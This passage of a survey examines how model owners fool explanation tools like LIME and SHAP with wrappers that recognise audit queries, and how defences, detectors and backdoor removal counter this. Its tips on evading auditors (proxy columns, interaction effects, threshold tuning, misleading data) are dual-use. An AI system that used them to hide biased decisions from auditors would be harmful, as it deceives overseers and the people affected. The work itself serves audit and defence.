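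The biased model uses only the sensitive feature, and the harmless model uses only one or two decoy features, usually columns of random numbers. The recovery rate is the share of test cases in which the explainer ranks the sensitive feature first. Since the biased model uses no other feature, an explainer whose queries all go to that model should score close to 100%.

### Drawing LIME's samples from a generative network

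For tabular data, LIME normally adds random noise to each column separately, which breaks the relationships between columns. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) instead takes the samples from CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables. In CTGAN, a generator produces artificial rows and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator trains until the discriminator can't easily tell them apart, so it trains against much the same kind of detector that the attacker uses.

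CTGAN-LIME steers the generator towards the categories of the case it is explaining, such as the defendant's race. The steering has to be loose, because LIME could not measure the effect of race if every sample had the same race. The discriminator then removes the least realistic rows, and LIME fits its linear model to the rest.

Saito and colleagues tested two attackers. One trained the detector on ordinary LIME samples, and the other had full access to the defender's generator. These are the recovery rates with the discriminator's filter switched on:

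| Data | Ordinary LIME | CTGAN-LIME, attacker unaware | CTGAN-LIME, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The defense works well on COMPAS, much less well on German Credit and hardly at all on Communities and Crime. On Communities and Crime, LIME still ranked the sensitive feature among the top ten of 100 features in 84% of cases with the unaware attacker and 83% with the aware one, but it tended to rank other features higher. The realistic samples may be part of the reason, because they keep the correlations in the data. If the white share of the population is correlated with several other columns, a linear model cannot easily separate its effect from theirs.

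For the two smaller data sets, Saito and colleagues also count how often the sensitive feature ranks in the top five. This is a weak test, because their versions of those data sets have only nine features, so a random ranking would put it there 56% of the time. On German Credit, CTGAN-LIME scored between 57% and 68%, and ordinary LIME scored about 65%.

Changing the sampler did not make the explanations clearly worse in other respects. For each explanation, Saito and colleagues checked how often the model made the same prediction for other inputs that matched the explained case on the features listed in the explanation. With the new sampler, the rate rose from 71% to 73% on COMPAS and from 75% to 78% on German Credit, and fell from 83% to 81% on Communities and Crime.

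### Three generators for LIME, SHAP and IME

SHAP is harder to fix than LIME. LIME can use a generated row whole, but SHAP has to combine it with some values from the case being explained, which can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience. In *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) therefore generate fill-in rows that resemble the case, where the generator allows it, so that the combined values are usually realistic together.

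They compare three generators:

- **A variational autoencoder** compresses a row into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Randomly switching off parts of the network makes each reconstruction slightly different.
- **An RBF network** describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters and draws new rows from them.
- **TreeEnsemble** builds random decision trees. To make a row, it follows a path down a tree, setting feature values on the way, and fills in the rest from the values found in the leaf it reaches.

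They also test IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by averaging over random orders of the features instead of fitting a regression. The table shows recovery rates for attacks with one decoy. TreeEnsemble was the best generator overall. An aware attacker trained the detector on TreeEnsemble samples, and an unaware one trained it on the explainer's ordinary samples.

| Explainer and data | Ordinary sampling | TreeEnsemble, attacker unaware | TreeEnsemble, attacker aware |
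|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |
| IME, COMPAS | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| IME, German Credit | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| IME, Communities and Crime | 8% | 0% | 0% |

For LIME, the results on the first two data sets are excellent, even with an aware attacker. For SHAP, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that better sampling increases robustness, but their figures support this only when the attacker is unaware. An aware attacker reduced the recovery rate on COMPAS to 20%, less than half the rate SHAP achieved with ordinary sampling. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that SHAP's mixing of values causes this, since a row that combines two realistic rows may not be realistic.

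Part of that drop occurred because the wrapper used the biased model on fewer real defendants. When the detector had trained on ordinary SHAP queries, the wrapper used the biased model for about 80% of real COMPAS defendants. When the detector had trained on TreeEnsemble samples, it mistook so many defendants for queries that the wrapper used the biased model for only 43%. In both cases, SHAP ranked race first about half as often as the wrapper used the biased model. The better generator therefore reduced the owner's discrimination but did not make SHAP better at exposing what remained.

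An owner can accept more of this loss to keep the bias hidden. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied the certainty threshold above which the wrapper treated an input as real and used the biased model. With a LIME wrapper trained on TreeEnsemble samples, the biased model decided 85% of real COMPAS cases at a 30% threshold and 14% at a 70% threshold.

Unmodified IME did well on COMPAS and German Credit, and the TreeEnsemble generator did not improve its results. The generator did reduce the number of samples IME needed, by 28% to 51% in most tests, with slightly larger errors. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend IME for sensitive uses, although it is slower than SHAP.

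They also argue that an inspector does not need a high recovery rate, since a few exposed cases are enough to raise suspicion. This is a good argument for LIME, which exposes no cases without the defense, but a weaker one for SHAP, which exposed many COMPAS cases without it. The inspector would also need to know how often race ranks first in explanations of an honest model, because correlated features alone can produce some such cases.

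Changing the sampler also affects explanations of models that were not built to fool the explainer. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja explained four such classifiers with the old and new samplers. LIME's scores changed considerably, while those from SHAP and IME changed little.

### When the generator is poor

If a generator misses a pattern in the data, the attacker's detector can use that pattern to tell generated samples from real ones. In Communities and Crime, several columns are shares of the same population, so they must add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think that their generators missed such strict rules while the detector learned something close to them. On this data set, LIME with TreeEnsemble or RBF samples never ranked the sensitive feature first, whichever samples the attacker had trained on.

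A poor generator can make LIME worse at finding a hidden feature than random noise does. On German Credit, LIME with samples from the variational autoencoder never recovered gender against any of the four attackers. Ordinary LIME recovered it every time against the attacker who had trained on the autoencoder's samples, because that attacker's detector did not recognise LIME's usual noise. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that they chose the autoencoder's settings badly. An auditor could easily make the same mistake without noticing, because an auditor who doesn't know which feature the owner has hidden can't calculate a recovery rate.

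The RBF generator failed differently. On COMPAS with one decoy, LIME's recovery rate with this generator was 100% when the attacker was unaware and 0% when the attacker had trained on RBF samples. Testing only against unaware attackers would have ranked it level with TreeEnsemble.

All of these methods need to learn from realistic data, which often only the model's owner has. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore want the law to require access to the training data of sensitive models. But an owner could still weaken the defense by supplying misleading data.

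CLIME, a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues, lets users who know the rules of the data state them as logical constraints, such as that nobody aged 22 has thirty years of work experience. It then samples only inputs that satisfy those constraints. CLIME needs no generator, but it excludes only the impossibilities that someone has thought of. EMaP, by Vu and colleagues, instead chooses the directions in which LIME changes inputs so that the altered data keep the overall shape of the original data.

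SHAP values also change with how the data encode each feature, for example when someone replaces age in years with age brackets, and better sampling does not address this.

### Two features that are always equal

Even with a perfect generator, a deeper problem remains. Suppose a model has two features that are always equal, so the only possible inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), and each is equally likely. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. Its output at (1,1) is 1 and its average output is 0.5, so the two features' Shapley values at (1,1) must add up to 0.5.

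Ordinary SHAP fills in the features outside the known set $S$ without regard to the known values. Researchers call the result an interventional Shapley value, because it describes what happens when somebody sets an input to a value. Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

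Here $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the features outside $S$. For the example, the two methods submit these queries:

| Known features | Interventional queries | Average output | Conditional queries | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0), (1,1) | 0.5 | (0,0), (1,1) | 0.5 |
| First | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | (1,1) | 1 |
| Second | (0,1), (1,1) | 0.5 | (1,1) | 1 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 | (1,1) | 1 |

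SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. With interventional SHAP, the first feature adds 0.5 in both orders and the second adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0. With conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes earlier in the order adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so both values are 0.25.

Interventional SHAP therefore gives the unused feature no credit, but it has to query the model with the impossible inputs (1,0) and (0,1), which a wrapper can recognise. Conditional SHAP avoids those inputs but gives the unused feature credit.

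This can also happen when the features don't match perfectly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) works out the general case. If the two features agree 90% of the time, conditional SHAP gives 0.30 and 0.20 at (1,1), while interventional SHAP still gives 0.5 and 0.

No sampling scheme can avoid the problem. A second model that outputs the second feature and ignores the first would match the first model on every input that can occur, so an explainer that submits only realistic queries has to give both models the same attribution. Interventional SHAP gives them opposite attributions, but it relies on their outputs for inputs that never occur, which are exactly the outputs a wrapper falsifies.

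### The dispute over which answer is right

The case for 0.5 and 0 assumes that the aim is to explain the model rather than the world. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that a feature's contribution is the effect of setting that input to its value. Observing the value would also provide information about the other features. Changing only the second column of an application would leave the output the same, so on this view the column deserves no credit. Taufiq and colleagues agree, and call explanations that credit unused features misleading.

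Conditional SHAP can also lower the score of a feature the model uses by splitting it among correlated features. If ten columns were always equal to each other and the model used only one, each would receive 0.05 instead of one receiving 0.5. A dishonest owner could exploit this by adding columns that closely follow race. Taufiq and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated data with 100 to 500 features, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. The model used almost only the first feature, but conditional SHAP ranked it first in fewer than half the cases, and less often as the number of features grew.

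The argument for 0.25 and 0.25 is that a model's outputs on impossible inputs affect nobody. The model is never trained on such inputs, so its outputs on them may be accidental. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a model can match the true function on all real data and still have very different interventional Shapley values. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, argue that a system trained only to find associations is unreliable outside its training data.

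Conditional SHAP may also suit an auditor looking for indirect discrimination. If a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, interventional SHAP gives race a score of zero, whereas conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero score. But conditional SHAP would also give race a nonzero score if the model used postcode for a legitimate reason, so the auditor would have to investigate further.

Interventional SHAP shows which inputs the model's formula uses, while conditional SHAP shows which features carry information about the model's decisions. An engineer debugging a model with no wrapper will usually want interventional SHAP. An auditor who suspects a wrapper cannot safely use it, because its results are reliable only if the owner's model behaves the same way on impossible inputs as on realistic ones.

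Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute. When a feature is continuous, such as income, the data may contain no other case with exactly the same value, so the explainer has to estimate the average. One approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's output when some features are missing. Taufiq and colleagues consider this harder than training the original model.

### ManifoldShap

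Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in missing features as interventional SHAP does, but counts only the queries that fall in a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs. A classifier $\hat g$ decides which queries those are:

$$v_{\text{man}}(S)\approx\frac{\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\hat g(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\hat g(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]}$$

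Suppose the explainer keeps an applicant's age of 22 and fills in 2, 30, 1 and 12 years of work from other rows. The model's outputs are 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. Ordinary SHAP averages all four and gets 0.6. ManifoldShap excludes the applicants with 30 and 12 years of work and averages the other two to get 0.35.

The defense has a guarantee similar to Lin and colleagues' limit for fully realistic queries. If two models differ by at most δ inside $\mathcal Z$, their values of $v_{\text{man}}(S)$ also differ by at most δ. A wrapper that gives the real model's answers everywhere in $\mathcal Z$ therefore has no effect on $v_{\text{man}}(S)$.

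Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on 500 cases from each of two datasets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime. Each decoy copied the value of the sensitive feature with a probability of 90% and was otherwise zero, which made it harder to dismiss than a random column. ManifoldShap ranked the sensitive feature first in most cases and never ranked a decoy first. Ordinary SHAP and conditional SHAP both ranked a decoy first more often than they did the sensitive feature.

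This test is much easier than a real audit because the wrapper and ManifoldShap used the same classifier, so the wrapper gave the real model's answer to every query that ManifoldShap counted. A real auditor would have to train a separate classifier. Wherever that classifier accepted inputs that the wrapper treated as an explainer's queries, the wrapper's harmless answers would affect the attribution. The experiment confirms the guarantee but does not show how well an auditor could meet its condition.

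ManifoldShap has the same problem as conditional SHAP with the two equal features. The only realistic inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), so it gives each feature 0.25. If the features agree only 90% of the time, the result depends on whether the auditor counts (1,0) and (0,1) as realistic. The attributions are 0.5 and 0 if they count and 0.25 each if they don't. Treating more inputs as realistic brings the attributions closer to interventional SHAP but also gives a wrapper more inputs on which it can interfere.

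Simulations show the same trade-off. Taufiq and colleagues tested a model with two features that had a correlation of 0.85, where the model's output depended only on the first. ManifoldShap wrongly ranked the second feature first in 4% of cases, while conditional SHAP did so in more than 30% and interventional SHAP in none. When they altered the model outside the realistic region, the rate rose to about 10% for ManifoldShap and more than 50% for interventional SHAP. When they raised the correlation to 0.99, ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional SHAP.

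A simpler idea is to multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unrealistic queries count for little. Yeh and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2022, but it explains the product rather than the model. Taufiq and colleagues give a striking example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}$:

$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

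The first feature cancels out, so the method assigns all the attribution to the second feature, which the model does not use. ManifoldShap ranked the first feature highest in more than 98% of cases.

ManifoldShap also works with a fairly poor density estimate, because it uses the estimate only to decide whether each query is realistic. In a simulation with 50 features, it ranked the right feature first in 80% of cases with a density model trained for 10 epochs and in 81% with the true density.

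In 2021, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares a case only with data near it. Taufiq and colleagues report that its developers showed in experiments that it resists changes to the model outside the data. They also note that it is not meant to measure the effect of setting a feature, so it does not settle the dispute between interventional and conditional values.

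### Projecting gradients onto the data manifold

Gradient methods don't query the model on synthetic rows, but they have the same weakness. A gradient has a component for every direction in input space, including directions in which realistic data never vary. The model's owner can change those components freely without changing any prediction on realistic data.

If the two equal features are continuous, all real data lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. The model $f(x)=x_1$ has the gradient $(1, 0)$. Adding $c(x_1-x_2)$ to the model leaves its output unchanged on that line, because the added term is zero there, but changes the gradient to $(1+c,\,-c)$. With $c=-1$, the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so all the credit moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

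Anders and colleagues proposed a defense in 2020 that removes the part of the gradient the data cannot check. It finds the tangent space, the set of directions in which realistic data vary near the input, and projects the gradient onto it:

$$h_{\text{proj}}(x)=TT^\top\nabla f(x)$$

The columns of $T$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the tangent space. In the example, $T$ has only one column, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projection turns (1, 0), (0, 1) and every other gradient of the form $(1+c,\,-c)$ into (0.5, 0.5), so the manipulation has no effect.

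The result also splits credit equally between a feature that the model uses and one that it ignores, as conditional SHAP does. The defender faces the same choice between an attribution that the owner can falsify and one that cannot separate features that move together. The defender must also estimate the tangent space from nearby data, for example by finding the directions in which those data vary most. If the estimate includes directions in which the real data do not vary, some of the manipulation remains.

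### Explaining a model from its recorded predictions

The wrapper cannot detect an explainer that submits no queries. Rawal and colleagues published such an explainer, Rule of Thumb, in August 2026. It needs only a set of real cases and the model's predictions for them, and measures how much each feature value helps to predict the model's output.

The method fits one additive model to all the recorded predictions. Each feature $j$ has its own function $f_j$, and the sum of these functions should predict the output $C(x)$ as well as possible, even when some features are missing:

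$$\min\ \sum_{J}p^{|J|}(1-p)^{d-|J|}\sum_x \ell\Big(C(x),\,F\big(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, $J$ is the set of features that remain, $p$ is the probability of keeping each of the $d$ features, and $\ell$ is an ordinary training loss. $G$ is a constant, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability if the model is a classifier. Training hides a random selection of features at each step, a technique known as dropout, instead of going through every possible $J$. The attribution for a case is the list of values $f_j(x_j)$.

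Rawal and colleagues reproduced the scaffolding attacks on the three usual data sets, with separate wrappers for LIME and SHAP. These are the recovery rates:

| Data and number of decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb, same wrapper | SHAP | Rule of Thumb, same wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
| COMPAS, 2 | 0.3% | 100% | 35.0% | 100% |
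| Communities and Crime, 1 | 0% | 89.5% | 4.0% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, 2 | 0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

These are the best recovery rates of any method in this group, especially on Communities and Crime, where the generators failed. Rule of Thumb never ranked a decoy first. The comparison across teams is only approximate, because their results for ordinary SHAP differ. With one decoy on COMPAS, it recovered race in 1.9% of cases here but in 43% in the tests by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja.

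The attacks also favored the method because the biased model used a single feature, which predicted its decisions almost perfectly, and the synthetic decoys were unrelated to that feature. Decoys that copied race 90% of the time, like those of Taufiq and colleagues, would also predict the decisions well and probably receive much of the attribution.

In the example of the two equal features, Rule of Thumb does not reveal which one the model uses. With a squared-error loss and a 50% chance of keeping each feature, it gives both a score of 0.33 at (1,1). The scores add up to 0.67 instead of 0.5 because each feature compensates for the other when the other is missing. Rule of Thumb therefore falls on the conditional side of the dispute, and Rawal and colleagues state that it measures how informative a feature is rather than what would happen if its value changed.

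Because of its additive form, Rule of Thumb can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model rejects younger men and older women, and all four combinations of age group and gender are equally common. Neither age nor gender alone helps to predict the decision, so Rule of Thumb would give both a score of zero, even though the model uses only these two features. Interventional SHAP would divide the credit equally between them. A model owner who knew that an auditor relied on Rule of Thumb could hide discrimination in such combinations.

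Rule of Thumb needs far less computation than the alternatives when there are many cases to explain. For a language model that predicted the outcomes of court appeals, its first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rule of Thumb also suits auditors who cannot submit their own inputs. Rawal and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act normally gives regulators access to a system's data sets but not the right to test it on new inputs. The auditor still has to be sure that the recorded predictions are the ones real people received, since an owner could replace them with the harmless model's answers before handing them over.

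## Detecting models that answer explanation queries differently

A realistic sampler is meant to stop a wrapper from recognising an explainer's queries. An auditor can instead let the wrapper recognise them and check its answers for signs that it switches between two models. Suppose a lender's real model rejects all women, and its harmless model decides by a column of random numbers. LIME makes an altered copy of a rejected woman's application, the wrapper recognises the copy as a query, and the harmless model approves it. The approval stands out if the real applicants most similar to the copy are women whom the lender rejected. Carmichael and Scheirer built a test on this idea that needs only the model's final decisions.

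### Scoring an answer against its neighbours

Their detector, KNN-CAD, takes its name from k-nearest neighbours and conditional anomaly detection. It works as follows:

1. The auditor collects real cases, submits them to the model and stores the answers.
2. For each new input, KNN-CAD obtains the model's answer and finds the k most similar stored cases. The tests used k = 15.
3. It divides these neighbours into those with the same answer as the new input and those with the other answer. One distance represents each group. In the tests, this was the distance to the group's farthest member.
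4. It combines the two distances into a score:

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

If the distance is 0.2 for neighbours with the same answer and 0.8 for those with the other answer, the score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, and the answer looks normal. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.2 and the answer looks suspicious. The score is 1 when all 15 neighbours have the same answer as the input and 0 when none do.

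A low score for one input is weak evidence, because the formula ignores how many neighbours are in each group. If 14 neighbours agree with the input and the farthest of them is 0.8 away, a single neighbour that disagrees at 0.2 brings the score down to 0.2. An honest model will produce some low scores wherever similar people fall on opposite sides of its approval threshold.

### Comparing real cases with explainer queries

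CAD-Detect therefore compares many scores at once. The auditor keeps back a tenth of the real cases, generates LIME or SHAP queries around them, and scores both the real cases and the queries against the other nine tenths. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the areas under the two cumulative distributions of scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this amounts to comparing the averages:

$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{queries}}$$

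If real cases average 0.85 and queries average 0.65, Δ is 0.20. CAD-Detect flags the model if Δ reaches a threshold the auditor chose.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on COMPAS, German Credit and Communities and Crime, with wrappers like those in Slack and colleagues' original work. The table shows Δ with and without a wrapper:

| Data and number of decoys | LIME, no wrapper | LIME, wrapper | SHAP, no wrapper | SHAP, wrapper |
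|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1 | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| COMPAS, 2 | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| German Credit, 1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime, 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Communities and Crime, 2 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With SHAP, CAD-Detect caught every attack without false alarms at thresholds from 0.00 to 0.12, but with LIME it did so only from 0.11 to 0.12.

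LIME has the narrower range because its queries lie farther from the real data. The nearest real cases are then a poor guide to how an honest model would answer, so even an honest model looks inconsistent. The distance also makes LIME queries easier for the wrapper to detect. Its detector was 99% accurate at telling them from real cases, compared with 71% to 85% for SHAP queries.

### Choosing the threshold before the audit

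Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing the results, but an auditor has to choose a threshold beforehand. With LIME, a threshold of 0.10 would have wrongly flagged the honest COMPAS model, and a threshold of 0.13 would have missed both wrappers on Communities and Crime.

Even a threshold inside the LIME range would be unreliable. Over ten repetitions, the scores of the honest COMPAS model and the Communities and Crime wrappers each had a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the whole range. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.115 would misclassify each of these models about three times in ten. For SHAP, a threshold of 0.06 would be about six standard deviations from the nearest score on either side.

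An auditor who can choose should therefore run CAD-Detect with SHAP. But the SHAP range also comes from only three honest models, and the classifiers in these tests were simple rules using one or two features. A company's real model may have a much more complicated boundary between approval and rejection, and nobody knows in advance what Δ it would have if it were honest.

An auditor could estimate this by training several honest models on similar data and measuring their Δ. A separate threshold for each data set would have made LIME usable on German Credit, where the scores were 0.07 and 0.18 with standard deviations of 0.02. On Communities and Crime, the scores would still have differed by only 0.03. The estimate also depends on how closely the auditor's models resemble the company's.

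### Discarding suspicious queries

CAD-Defend tries to recover the true explanation. It scores each query before LIME or SHAP uses it, discards those that score below a threshold, and generates replacements until there are enough. The tests used a threshold of 0.75, so a query was kept only if its distance to neighbours with the other answer was at least three times its distance to neighbours with the same answer.

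To judge the explanations, Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well their rankings matched the features the model really used. Higher is better:

| Data and number of decoys | LIME, wrapper | LIME, wrapper and CAD-Defend | SHAP, wrapper | SHAP, wrapper and CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS, 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit, 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
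| Communities and Crime, 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Communities and Crime, 2 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

CAD-Defend improved the explanations in all ten tests. It fell short most clearly on Communities and Crime with LIME and one decoy, where the sensitive feature ranked second more often but did not rank first more often.

The filter also changes explanations of honest models. On Communities and Crime without a wrapper, it raised SHAP's score from 0.08 to 0.20 and lowered LIME's from 0.21 to 0.16. So some of the improvement in the table may have little to do with the wrapper. Queries near the approval line are the most likely to fail the filter, and they are also the ones that show which features change the decision.

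Carmichael and Scheirer also report that the defended explanations differed little from those of an unattacked model, with an average squared difference of at most 0.05 per feature. When the data has many features, an average this small can hide large errors in a few of them. If two of an explanation's 100 features are each off by 0.5 and the rest are exact, the average squared difference is only 0.005.

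### What the queries cost

CAD-Detect needs few queries. On COMPAS, Δ stabilized after about 1,000 explainer queries, whereas explaining every test case would take millions. KNN-CAD worked almost as well with a tenth of the stored cases. Collecting realistic cases may be harder than running the queries, since the auditor can't simply generate them.

CAD-Defend needs more queries, because it must obtain the model's answer before it can decide whether to discard a query. LIME used 5,000 queries per explanation in these tests. If half the queries fail the filter, each explanation takes about 10,000 queries, and if nine in ten fail, it takes about 50,000. The search may never finish if the threshold is badly chosen, so the auditor has to limit the number of rounds or relax the threshold.

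A sudden burst of queries can also alert the company. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend limiting the rate of queries and mixing those about different cases, since a long run of nearly identical applications would reveal that an explainer is in use. They did not test a wrapper that operates only some of the time, which would shift Δ less but also hide less.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a company that knows it is being audited. The protocol, designed for fairness audits, makes the company label a large set of cases without learning which answers the auditor will use. If the auditor uses 500 answers out of 50,000, a company that wants to falsify 100 of those 500 has to falsify about 10,000 in all, which is much easier to notice. The company can still see the contents of the cases, so a wrapper could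 recognise unrealistic inputs among them.

### Checking an explanation against real cases

An auditor can also test a finished explanation without submitting any synthetic inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AXE. If an explanation ranks income first, AXE finds the real applicants with the most similar incomes and checks whether the decisions they received predict the decision being explained. It repeats this for every case, using the top features of each explanation, and reports how often the prediction is correct.

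They tested AXE on ten wrappers for the same three data sets, comparing explanations that named the sensitive feature with explanations that named a decoy. The sensitive feature predicted at least 95% of the decisions and the decoys at most 77%, so AXE ranked the correct explanation higher every time. Two older measures, which alter the inputs and measure how the output changes, were wrong in half of their 20 comparisons because the wrappers distorted their results too.

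AXE compares explanations of the same model, so the auditor doesn't need to know what score an honest model would have. However, these decoys were poor predictors of the decisions, and AXE, like Rule of Thumb, would have more difficulty with decoys that were closely correlated with race.

### Comparing explanations with an ensemble of models

Some companies may supply the explanations themselves, and can then edit the scores without a wrapper. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) study this for text classifiers, using Grad-CAM explanations that score each word. They alter the explanations either by setting the scores of certain words to zero or by multiplying every score by a random factor between 1 − k and 1 + k.

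Their most successful method that needs no labelled examples of deception is ConsistencyChecker. It trains 35 substitute models to imitate the company's reported decisions, computes a Grad-CAM explanation from each, and averages the explanations. The company's explanations are probably false if they are much farther from this average than the substitutes' explanations usually are.

Suppose the substitutes give a word an average score of 0.4 and typically differ from that average by 0.1, a squared difference of 0.01. Leaving the word out produces a squared difference of 0.16, which is easy to detect. Leaving out two words with scores of 0.2 produces 0.04 for each, or 0.08 in total, so the same amount of hidden importance is harder to detect when spread over more words.

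Random distortion adds $a^2k^2/3$ on average to the squared difference of a word whose true score is $a$. For a score of 0.4, this is 0.034 when k = 0.8 but 0.002 when k = 0.2, well below the ordinary variation between models. As expected from this, ConsistencyChecker reliably caught distortion at k = 0.8 on film reviews but missed some cases below that. It needed somewhat stronger distortion on abstracts of scientific papers, where the substitutes varied more.

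A detector trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations was more than 90% accurate when the manipulation was strong. For very slight manipulation, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the detector also requires someone who can label the examples correctly.

The ensemble works best when the auditor knows what kind of model the company uses. Detection was easier when the 35 substitutes differed only in their training data than when their architectures also varied. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that their own method needs one detector instead of 35 networks.

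Readers are unlikely to notice such deception without help. Schneider and colleagues showed people film reviews with the model's classification and a supporting explanation, and asked whether the classification was correct. The 140 participants whose answers they kept rated true classifications an average of 3.74 on a five-point scale, and reversed ones 3.58.

### Removing a backdoor

The methods above miss a backdoor if none of the auditor's cases contains its hidden trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, therefore try to disable the backdoor instead of detecting it. Their 2024 defense addresses a gap that Baniecki and Biecek found in 2023.

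The defense replaces batch normalization, which during normal use rescales each channel of the network's internal signal with values stored during training:

$$z_{\text{out}}=\gamma\,\frac{z-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat v+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat v$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 backdoored networks with the originals and concluded that the learned parameters help carry the backdoor. Their replacement, channel-wise feature normalization, drops $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and uses the mean and variance of the images currently being processed. If a trigger raises a channel's values from about 1 to about 5 in all of these images, subtracting the stored mean of 1 leaves most of the shift, but subtracting the current mean of 5 removes it.

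The defense needs no retraining. These are the results for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 images with a trigger, where the map error is the mean squared difference from the original network's map:

| What the trigger changes | Map error: before defense | Map error: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map only | 0.33 | 0.05 | 89% | 85% |
| The map and the prediction | 0.35 | 0.04 | 10% | 84% |
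| The prediction only | 0.02 | 0.03 | 10% | 83% |

The defense cut the success rate of the two backdoors that targeted the prediction from 100% to at most 1%. Training the network with softplus, which helps against small changes to the input, gave little protection against these backdoors.

The defense was much less reliable for networks whose backdoor targeted plain gradient maps. On traffic signs, one such backdoor still changed the prediction in 57% of cases. For another backdoor, which was designed to change only the map, the defense itself reduced accuracy on triggered images from 80% to 10%. Kadir and colleagues attribute the weak results to the instability of gradient maps, but this instability would not explain the wrong predictions.

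The defender must also be able to replace the network's batch normalization layers, which rules out networks without such layers and auditors with only query access. The method works best when it processes more than five images at a time. Kadir and colleagues tried two attacks that left the original batch normalization parameters unchanged. Both reduced accuracy on clean images from 91% to about 12%, which any routine test would reveal. A more careful attack might reduce accuracy less.

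### Models that mislead consistently

CAD-Detect tests whether a model's answers to synthetic inputs conflict with its answers to real ones. It therefore can't detect misleading attributions from a single model that answers both in the same way. For example, a lender's model might use postcode as a stand-in for race, so that race gets an attribution of about zero. Because the model treats LIME's synthetic applicants exactly as it treats real ones, both groups might have an average KNN-CAD score of 0.85, giving a Δ of 0. A low Δ is evidence against a wrapper, but it doesn't show that the model is fair or that its explanations are informative.

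In August 2026, Kumar and Kasyap, in *Crushing the Evidence*, reported that CAD-Detect failed to flag models that mislead consistently.

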